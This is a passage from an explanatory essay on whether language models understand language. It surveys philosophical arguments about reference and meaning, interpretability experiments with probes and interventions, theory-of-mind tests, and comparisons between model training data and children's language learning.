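| Matching structure | yes | yes, because a model's internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
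| Community | yes | yes, through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback | Patrick Butlin |

The dispute between "all syntax" and "inference only" is about inference, but Søgaard suspects that it is largely about terminology. Models do well on tests of synonyms and of what follows from a sentence, and they are too small to have memorised all their training text. He thinks most sceptics, if pressed, would accept that models draw inferences but would call this syntax.

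The middle three positions in the table differ over reference. Søgaard's evidence for matching structure includes programs that successfully align one vector space with another. He calls the kind of reference this supports "weak" because it connects a model's words to another representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors, and not to the world itself.

The "community" and "chatbots only" positions disagree about whether post-training makes a difference to reference. Butlin favours chatbots because they rely on what people tell them about particular parts of the world. Søgaard objects that fine-tuning might happen to leave a model's weights exactly as they were. Butlin's view would then imply that only one of two identical models could refer to anything. If people copied both models, nobody could tell the copies apart by examining them.

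Causal theories of reference already have the kind of consequence Søgaard finds absurd. If a forger makes a perfect copy of a banknote, only the one from the state printer is money. Someone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument has little reason to object that history makes a difference between identical things. A more useful question is whether post-training changes anything that matters for meaning. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that post-training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. Others argue that post-training gives internal states the function of tracking facts, a claim that experiments can partly test.

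Søgaard favours a sixth position, in which reference can come from both internal structure and chains of use. Colour words might depend mainly on internal structure, and proper names on chains of use. This is sensible, because "Peano" and "red" need not get their reference in the same way.

### "Only arithmetic" and "only prediction"

A popular argument against understanding needs no philosophy of reference:

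1. Everything a language model does is floating-point arithmetic.
2. Arithmetic involves no understanding.
3. So a language model understands nothing.

The first premise is true of the model's calculations. The second is true of a single multiplication, but the conclusion requires it to be true of every possible arrangement of multiplications. A chess program, for example, plays chess very well even though no single multiplication in it does.

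Searle made the point better when he said that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and a program that simulates a chess player makes real moves. Searle's argument works only if understanding is more like rain than addition, and computers' use of floating-point numbers has no bearing on that. The AND gate gives sceptics a better argument, because it shows that a calculation alone doesn't determine what its symbols stand for.

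Landgrebe and Smith (2023) similarly argue in *Why machines do not understand* that language becomes a sequence of inert symbols once people store it on hard drives or in library books. This describes stored text fairly, but a running model also transforms the symbols, and the question is whether that makes a difference.

Another common argument is that a model only predicts tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a version of it to defend their claim that models lack intentions. They argue that training consists entirely of token prediction, so any beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens. This is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which mistakes the training task for a full description of the model. The task specifies how training scores an answer but not how the model arrives at it. A model that has to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" could have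 memorised 408 or could multiply, and would get the same score either way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of training also overlooks much of post-training.

Refuting a bad argument against understanding does not show that language models understand. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It would pass any test of conversation, but few people would say that it understood what it said. Language models differ from Blockhead because they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text and can memorise only a limited amount. But there are many possibilities between looking everything up and understanding as people do, including using a large collection of shortcuts that each work in a few situations. Søgaard argues that a model without enough memory must guess, and that guessing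 requires semantics, but some guesses require only a good shortcut.

### Does understanding have to feel like anything?

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that, in ordinary usage, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. Harnad agrees that something is missing without experience. He says GPT-4 has the "doing" side of understanding to an astonishing extent but lacks the felt side, which is what it feels like to understand a sentence such as "The cat is on the mat". But he adds that nobody knows why a robot that could do everything a person does would need feelings as well.

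On the other side, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. When the mathematician Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group, it had consequences that no one had thought of, and mathematicians are still discovering them. They argue that meaning therefore extends beyond what anyone is aware of, and that a system can work with it without being conscious. The example supports the first claim better than the second. Unproved theorems about groups show that a structure can exist without anyone being aware of it, but an unread textbook also contains that structure without understanding it. The argument still needs evidence that a model uses the structure.

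Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks people should stop talking about "fake understanding" until someone can distinguish it from real understanding. That is good advice for anyone designing a test, but the two could still differ even if no one can tell them apart.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for understanding either. Someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them is conscious and acts on purpose, but doesn't understand the text. He thinks the copyist lacks commitment to a claim that could turn out to be wrong, and that language models lack this too because their training optimises probabilities rather than truth. His example shows that consciousness isn't enough to understand a text. His conclusion about models is less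 secure, because it relies on a description of their training and he doesn't consider in detail what the trained models do.

None of this shows whether understanding requires consciousness. That depends on whether "understand" means, in part, having a conscious experience. People use the word both ways, and no discovery about language models could show that one usage is correct.

### Which premises evidence could settle

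Some premises in these arguments are claims about how models work or behave, which researchers can test. Others are claims about what meaning is.

| Premise | Could evidence about models settle it? |
|---|---|
| A text-only learner will fail at practical requests | Yes, and chatbots' answers already count against it |
| A model has the same internal state for both kinds of bat | Yes; it is false of contextual vectors |
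| A model has learned the inferences that connect its concepts | Yes, with unfamiliar cases and interventions |
| Post-training changes what a model's internal states track | In part, but what they have the job of tracking also depends on a theory of representation |
| Conceptual role is meaning, and not just evidence of it | No |
| Borrowing a word's reference requires an intention | No |
| Understanding has to feel like something | No |

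The last three are not simply matters of taste, because a theory of meaning also applies to people. If speakers needed explicit beliefs about linguistic conventions, small children's words would be meaningless, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit beliefs. If speakers needed personal contact with the things they name, Luke could not say anything about Peano, and most people could not talk about ancient Rome. At the other extreme, if a causal link to meaningful text were enough, the words of a model that had learned only where to put capital letters would refer to things.

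## Evidence from inside language models

Some of the philosophical arguments depend on how a model computes its answer to a question. Researchers can record every number in that computation, change some of them and run the model again on the same text, which nobody can do with a brain. But it is hard to decide what a pattern of numbers has to do to count as a representation of something.

Millière and Buckner require that the state carry information about what it represents (the information condition) and that the model use that information (the use condition). A probe can test the first condition, but testing the second takes an intervention.

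### The keys to the cabinet

Their worked example is the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second does the same for the most recent noun. For this phrase the state is (1, −1). A probe is a classifier that researchers fit to states from sentences whose subjects they have already labelled as singular or plural, then check on new sentences. Here the first number alone gives the answer, so the probe is always right.

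Two models could have the same states and do different things with them:

| | chooses the verb by | verb | verb after researchers change the first number to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| model A | the first number | are | is |
| model B | the second number | is | is |

The probe scores 100% on both models, so only the intervention shows that model B ignores the subject. In a real experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

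Probes can also learn the wrong thing. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. They may have learned to detect simple, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

A representation must also be capable of error. Suppose model A reads "The key to the cabinets", its first number comes out as 1, and it writes "are". The state could be wrong about the subject, or it could correctly register "a plural subject or a plural noun nearby". The fox at dusk raised the same problem. Millière and Buckner answer it by appealing to the state's function. Training kept this state because tracking the subject helped the model predict verbs, so its function is to track the subject, and here it has failed to do so.

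Once that standard is met, researchers can find where a mistake came from. If the probe reads "plural" and changing the first number to −1 produces "is", the wrong state probably caused the wrong verb. If the probe reads "singular" and the model still writes "are", the mistake happened later in the calculation.

### Alice, Bob and their capitals

Agreement is a fact about grammar. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied facts that a model has to pick up from a short text. One of their texts places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. The static vectors would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped countries, so the model has to record who goes with which country as it processes the text. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds a tag to each word's internal state:

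- state for "France" = vector for France + country tag 1
- state for "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2

"Alice" and "Bob" get matching tags for people. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

Averaging over many texts cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. The researchers added this difference to the state for the first country and subtracted it from the state for the second, which swaps the tags. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Swapping the people's tags as well should restore the original answers. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, judged by the original text:

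| tags swapped | questions about the first person | questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When the researchers made the same changes with random vectors, accuracy never fell below 0.97.

Within a single text, the tags hold information about where Bob lives, and the model uses them to answer questions. The cosine similarity between "Bangkok" and "Thailand" can't provide that information, because it measures only how close the two words are. The tags also transfer from one task to another, so they are not tied to capitals. But the texts were short and artificial, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

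*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to texts that give several facts about each object, such as where a brush was made and where it was designed. The models' states work like a grid, with one index for the object and another for the relation, and changing the states changes the answers systematically. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the state for a single token can carry information about both the current person or thing and the previous one, but the models tested could use the information about the previous one only in limited ways. Newer frontier models succeeded at a task that requires using that information, so they may have a better mechanism.

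### When a network learns the pattern

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied what makes a network learn an abstract mechanism instead of a shortcut. They trained small networks on puzzles made from arbitrary tokens. After the example "x y y", the network has to complete "p q" with "q", and after "x y x", with "p". They averaged the network's internal state at the third token for each pattern, swapped one average for the other, and counted how often the network's answer switched to match the other pattern.

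The intervention almost never worked on networks trained on 200 examples, which also failed on new puzzles. It worked every time on networks trained on 100,000 examples or more. In some training sets, each token always played the same role, so a "y" in third place was enough to reveal the pattern. Networks trained on these puzzles still solved nearly all new puzzles of the same kind, but the intervention almost never worked on them. It worked 98% of the time on networks whose training tokens could play either role.

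The two kinds of network had almost the same test scores but quite different mechanisms. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks trained with fixed roles and a small vocabulary failed. Even simple networks without attention learned the abstract mechanism, so Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than the network's design. Language models train on extremely varied text, which should favour such mechanisms, but the experiments cover only small networks and artificial tasks.

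### Opposites in three languages

Models can also tell opposites from synonyms, a distinction that cosine similarity alone can't show. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's internal states down into features, components that respond to something a person can recognise. Features for smallness and for oppositeness were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer.

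The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model produced a word like "little". When they replaced "small" with "hot", it produced the word for "cold". So the model handles the relation and the word separately and can combine them in new ways.

Researchers usually find features by training a second network to rewrite each internal state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that this method can pick up statistical artefacts that the model doesn't use. Researchers can check for this by intervening on a feature and seeing whether the model's output changes.

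### Othello boards and maps of the world

The best-known early study of this kind used the board game Othello, in which a single move can flip whole lines of the opponent's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it a board or the rules. They left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, yet the model produced legal moves even in games that began with those openings.

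Their probes read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal states, with error rates as low as 1.7%. At first only complicated probes worked, and a complicated probe might compute part of the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes also worked if they were trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Both teams also altered the part of the internal state that represented a disc, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

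This is strong evidence of representation, but Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the board, so the model can work out the whole position from text. Ordinary text often leaves such facts open, as when a sentence mentions a kettle without indicating whether it is hot. Beckmann and Queloz also describe later work that found many local rules in the Othello model, including one that updates certain squares only after a move to A4 when particular neighbouring squares are occupied. The board can therefore be readable from the model's internal states even if no single procedure keeps track of it.

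Researchers have found maps in ordinary language models as well. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read latitude, longitude and historical period from Llama 2. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an earlier study in which every model tested encoded countries' coordinates and shared borders better than chance. These results mostly concern the information condition. People tend to mention Lyon alongside other French towns, so a model could get much of such a map from counts of neighbouring words without using it as a map. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a match in structure isn't enough for reference, because one can find some match between almost any two sets of things.

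### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can also predict well without a coherent map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this with the model that gave accurate routes through Manhattan while implying roads that don't exist. They tested whether the model allowed the same onward journeys after different routes to the same junction. If it accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after another, its map is inconsistent. This inconsistency has practical effects. When 1% of the streets were closed, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

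In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained another model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had been using Newton's law of gravity should have learned this easily, since the law gives the force in terms of the masses and the distance between them. But the formulas that best fitted its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

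Both models were small and specially trained, so the results don't show that chatbots lack coherent maps. But an engineer has to test a model with closed roads to find out whether it can handle them.

### Two ways to add

Addition shows the difference between a general method and a collection of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock-style addition with 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 gives 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

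The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add two numbers, it combines two rotations, then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is the number of turns the circle makes as c goes from 0 to 113. The right answer always scores 1, but with a single value of k some wrong answers score almost as high. Combining several values separates them. The network used five, but k = 1 and k = 20 are enough to show the effect for 55 + 71:

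| possible answer | score with k = 1 | score with k = 20 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining several calculations. One puts the sum at about 92, another gives its last digit as 5, and a third gives its last two digits as 95. Together, these results make 95 the most likely answer. None of the calculations carries out the whole method that children learn at school.

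Using several shortcuts at once doesn't rule out understanding, since a shopkeeper might also estimate a total and check its last digit. But the shortcuts do make a correct answer weaker evidence of a general method, because ones that work for two-digit numbers may fail for longer numbers.

### Understanding by degrees

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds by what they connect:

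| kind of understanding | what the model needs | example |
|---|---|---|
| conceptual | one feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing | a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| state of the world | links between features that record facts, and in some cases keep up with changes | the Othello board |
| principled | a compact procedure that replaces memorised cases | clock-style addition |

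The bridge feature responds to descriptions in several languages and to photographs. When Anthropic's researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model's replies turned to the bridge in every conversation. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but a result from such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

The account applies to mechanisms, and a single model contains many. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that raises the probability of sports in general and another that goes from the name to basketball. In logic problems, pathways that respond to an argument's content can outweigh one that handles its form correctly. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than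 one about apples being fruit.

Millière and Buckner point out that people show a similar bias. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in being able to override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They also report evidence that researchers can partly separate a model's mechanisms. Removing weights that matter for only a few inputs suppressed the recitation of memorised text and the recall of facts, but largely spared logical reasoning.

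This framing is better than asking whether a model as a whole understands. But the word "understanding" overstates what the clock-arithmetic network has learned, which is only a principle. The network doesn't connect 13 with counting apples or being a teenager, so in the conceptual-role sense it understands "13" less well than a chatbot that adds by shortcuts.

### What post-training selects for

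Most of these experiments leave open whether an internal state has the job of tracking anything outside text. Training on next-token prediction seems to give it only the job of predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can change this:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so.
2. A model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
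3. In post-training, people reward answers for being true, among other things, and what is true depends on the world.
4. So post-training can select states for carrying information about the world, and those states then refer to it.

The second step resembles inherited reference, but information passes down the chain, not just the use of a name. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them.

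On this account, a model's words can refer to things without a camera, and adding a camera isn't enough to make them refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link words to sights and movements in great detail. But its training, like that of a text-only model, would reward it only for predicting records that people had produced.

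The third step is the weak point, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training favours a state that tracks their opinion over one that tracks the facts. The argument is stronger for programming, where a computer can test the answer by running it. It is also stronger for robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a blog post on the published version of their paper that some newer systems learn from images, language and movement together, so training can select states that help a robot act successfully.

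Selection can preserve a state as well as create one, so Schüle's point that post-training leaves a model's representations largely unchanged is a weaker objection than it seems. Researchers could compare a model before and after post-training and use interventions to see which states contribute to the rewarded answers. This would test whether the selection took place, but not the first step of the argument, which is a theory of what reference is.

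Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that having states with content amounts to understanding language or being conscious. They also think the content may not match human concepts, so a state that responds to "kettle" might track something slightly different from kettles. Even if the state does track kettles in general, a text-only chatbot still has no access to the particular kettle on a user's stove.

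Interventions can't show whether a model has experiences either. When researchers turned up Claude's bridge feature, it said that its physical form was the bridge itself, "with its beautiful orange color". The change in the feature explains this answer without supposing that the model felt like a bridge. A model's ordinary statements about itself also come from internal states. Researchers may be able to trace the statements to those states, but they have no accepted way to tell whether being in them feels like anything.

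## Comparisons with children

When people say that a language model is as smart as a six-year-old, they may mean that it scores as well as a six-year-old on tests, that it needed no more data than a child to do so, or that it learned in a similar way. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a pocket calculator is better at long division than most six-year-olds, but it never learned anything. The evidence that language models are like children is strongest for their scores and weakest for the way they learn.

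### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

At around age four, children begin to understand that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this with false-belief tasks. In one version, a child finds out that a crayon box contains sweets, then has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. To answer "crayons", the child has to set aside what he or she knows. Psychologists call the broader ability to reason about what people think and want "theory of mind".

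Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. In the early version of his study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), the 2020 version of GPT-3 performed at the level of children aged three and a half, and a January 2022 version performed at the level of six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 performed at the level of nine-year-olds, according to *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023).

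Kosinski then made the test stricter. Keller and Eisenmann note that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) also adds to each task three stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four stories. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly, which a program guessing between two answers would manage once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but those children had not taken this test.

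Ullman altered the original stories in ways that should change what a character believes. In one of them, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. After each of the changes below, Sam has no good reason to expect chocolate:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
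|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In one story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thinks the cat is in the basket. In another case, an accidental extra space changed the most probable answer from "popcorn" to "chocolate". Ullman compares such results to those of a program that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261. The program's average is excellent, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned to multiply.

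### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. More recently, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. It used new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, because the originals might by then have been in the training text. The models scored 91% of the available points on five of the alterations but only 6% on the other two.

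In both of the difficult alterations, someone moves an object while another person is away. In one, the containers are see-through, and in the other, the object sits on top of them. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower when he comes back, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that he would look on the chest.

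According to de Haan and colleagues, these changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the room. But Claude may have made its remark simply because it matched the story to a famous one and overlooked the change. A reader could also take the question to be about the moment Adu walks in, before he looks around. The models in this study are no longer the best available, so the result may be out of date.

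Adults who know where an object is tend to let this influence their guess about where someone else will look for it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in GPT-5 on a standard false-belief task. The model gave a probability of almost 100% to the place that matched the character's belief.

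In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a character a particular belief, rather than work out what the character already believed. The models did this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat a group of adults. But its success depended more on the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than the adults' did.

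### What a false-belief test measures

Kosinski argued that if language models pass the tests that psychologists give to children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejected this choice. A test can be good evidence of theory of mind in children because of what else we know about them. Children have encountered far less language than a model has, and there are reasons to think their minds are built differently. A model might pass because it has read hundreds of similar stories, which is an unlikely explanation for a child's success.

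Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the mirror test raises the same problem. An animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that touches its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be good for animals. Similarly, a model could use the fact that forks are usually in kitchens to predict correctly that Anne will look for her fork there, without taking account of what she has seen.

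Failures can also mislead. Some young children who fail a standard test show signs of the ability when psychologists remove the test's other difficulties. Similarly, a model that fails when the bag is transparent might have trouble with transparency rather than beliefs. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. The wording of a story can also affect the answer. If it mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included this and infer that she has to rely on the label.

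One of the new stories shows how a test can miss an ability. Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning mode off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, saying that Jake had just put the toys there. The model could evidently work out the answer, although it may have taken the question as a hint that its first reply was wrong.

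A false-belief score therefore reveals little about how a model gets its answers. An intervention would be more informative. If the model keeps track of what Sam has seen, changing that record should alter its predictions about Sam but not its predictions about the bag.

### 100 million words and 15 trillion tokens

A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would be 150,000 times as much language if every token were a word. Many tokens are only parts of words, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.

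Published comparisons of models' and children's exposure to language vary widely. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a trillion words as 1,000 times what a 13-year-old has experienced, which implies that the child has experienced about a billion words rather than 100 million.

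All these figures compare a child's exposure to language with the amount of data engineers used, which may be far more than a model needs to learn a language. Llama 3.1 also learned about law, chemistry and programming from its 15 trillion tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is a better guide to what a model needs because it limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track.

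One of its tests, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs such as the acceptable "She might not ever argue" and the unacceptable "She might probably ever argue". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing gets 50%. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave BLiMP to much larger models. Two results from the 2026 challenge come close to those models' scores. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports one of them, the best English score in the multilingual track as of May, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the other.

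| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| A leading entry in the smaller track | 10 million words | 72.3% |
| Best English score in the multilingual track | about 100 million words | 80.8% |
| Pythia 12B | 286 billion tokens | 82.9% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 84.9% |

The researchers used different testing software, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, a model can learn most of the grammar in this test from about as many words as a child hears. Models do worse on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge where guessing also gets 50%. The highest score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5% when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared. Children learn much of what they know about the world without hearing about it.

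These models don't learn from the same language that a child hears, either. Only 29 million of the 100 million words that the organisers supply are speech to children, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Another 26 million come from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. The 2025 rules also let a model train on the whole collection ten times. More speech to children would not necessarily help, since *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which such speech did not consistently help models learn grammar.

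The most successful methods have not been the most childlike either. Many teams have trained their models on easy text first, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changing a model's design or training objective worked better. In a review of the first challenge, Wilcox and its other organisers (2025) concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, but not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use.

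### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on data closer to a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between six months and two years old. The network learned to give similar vectors to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different vectors to mismatched frames and words. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time.

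Guessing would score 25%. A learner who knew 49% of the words and guessed the rest would score about 62% (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.25 ≈ 0.62). The network had no built-in knowledge of language, and it connected words to things in a way that a text-only model cannot. This is good evidence that a simple learning method can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience.

But the network was given written transcripts, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The network also benefited from the child's choices about where to look, because adults often talk about what a child is looking at. And knowing which picture goes with "ball" is only a small part of what a two-year-old knows about balls. The child also knows that they roll and that someone might throw one back.

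### Is the ratio fair?

Children see and touch things as well as hear words, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics notes, and these signals arrive together, so a child may hear "cup" while holding one. Other people also respond when a child points or speaks. Every child starts with a brain that evolved over millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights. If all of this counts as data, the child's total is far higher than 100 million words. But nobody knows how many words an hour of sight or touch equals, so there is no single fair ratio between a child's data and a model's.

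This is a good objection to the ratio, but it doesn't show that the extra senses explain children's efficiency. Blind children also learn to talk, so sight can't be essential. Adding pictures hasn't yet helped models much, either. No team beat the organisers' own models in the BabyLM track for text and images in 2024, and models that learn from both were still difficult to train in 2025. But captioned still images are a poor substitute for a child's everyday experience. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition to encourage research on the gap between infants and models that learn from more than text.

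### What models learn first

Even with the same scores and the same data, a model might learn differently from a child. Shah and colleagues looked for similarities between models and children during the models' training. They used Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes whose developers saved 154 copies of each model as it trained. The researchers tested how well these copies compared numbers, judged grammar, recognised typical members of a category, and completed patterns in Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test that the researchers rewrote as lists of numbers.

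For the number test, the researchers used cosine similarity. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, such as 8 and 9, so the vectors for such pairs should have higher cosines. This was true in the study's open models, whose vectors the researchers could examine. A straight line based on the distance between two numbers accounted for 52% to 96% of the variation in cosine similarity. But cosines were poor at identifying typical members of a category, such as a sparrow among birds. In the same models, the correlation between cosines and people's judgements was between −0.14 and 0.22, whereas GPT-4 reached 0.56 when the researchers asked it directly.

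Scores on all four tests barely changed at first, then rose steadily for a while, between 250 million and 7 billion tokens for grammar and between 1 billion and 20 billion for reasoning. Children also learn most of their grammar before school and keep improving at reasoning puzzles through adolescence. The match is weak, as Shah and colleagues say, because two abilities would come in the right order half the time by chance and the periods overlap. The amounts of language also differ. Pythia's grammar starts to improve quickly only after more words than a child encounters in a whole childhood, by many estimates.

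Shah and colleagues suggest that the earliest stage of training gives a model something like the structure that children are born with. If so, some of the model's extra data substitutes for what evolution gave the child. However, their tests measure only when scores begin to rise and don't compare the model's structure with a newborn's.

The order in which models learn words matches children's even less well. BabyLM's organisers track how the probability a model gives each word changes during training to estimate when the model learned it, then compare the order with records of children's vocabularies. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a significantly negative correlation for the standard GPT-2 model in the 2026 challenge, meaning that the model tended to learn later the words that children learn early. One of the paper's own models showed no reliable correlation.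 Part of the reason may be that words like "of" are very common in text, while children's early words often name people, animals and toys.

### Exploring and borrowing

According to the Max Planck Institute, Caroline Rowland and colleagues think children learn language so quickly because of how they learn, not how much they hear. Children crawl towards toys, put them in their mouths and point at whatever interests them, and each new skill gives them new things to learn from. Rowland contrasts this with AI systems, which learn mostly by passively processing written text.

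That describes pre-training well, but engineers also train current models by rewarding successful answers, so the models' learning is no longer entirely passive. The 2025 BabyLM Challenge tested another form of active learning, in which a small model wrote text and a larger one gave it feedback. Some entries beat the organisers' own models, but scores were generally higher in the 100-million-word track, where models learned from text alone. Feedback from a language model is a poor substitute for a parent who notices what a child is pointing at, so these results are weak evidence for or against Rowland's theory. Cultures differ greatly in how much adults talk to small children, but The Transmitter notes that children's rates of learning differ little or not at all, which is harder to reconcile with the social part of the theory.

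The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have already learned. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) retells the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add carrots and onions. For a language model, the vegetables are the text that people wrote and the feedback they gave in post-training. Children, in Gopnik's view, find out for themselves how the world works by trying things that nobody has shown them.

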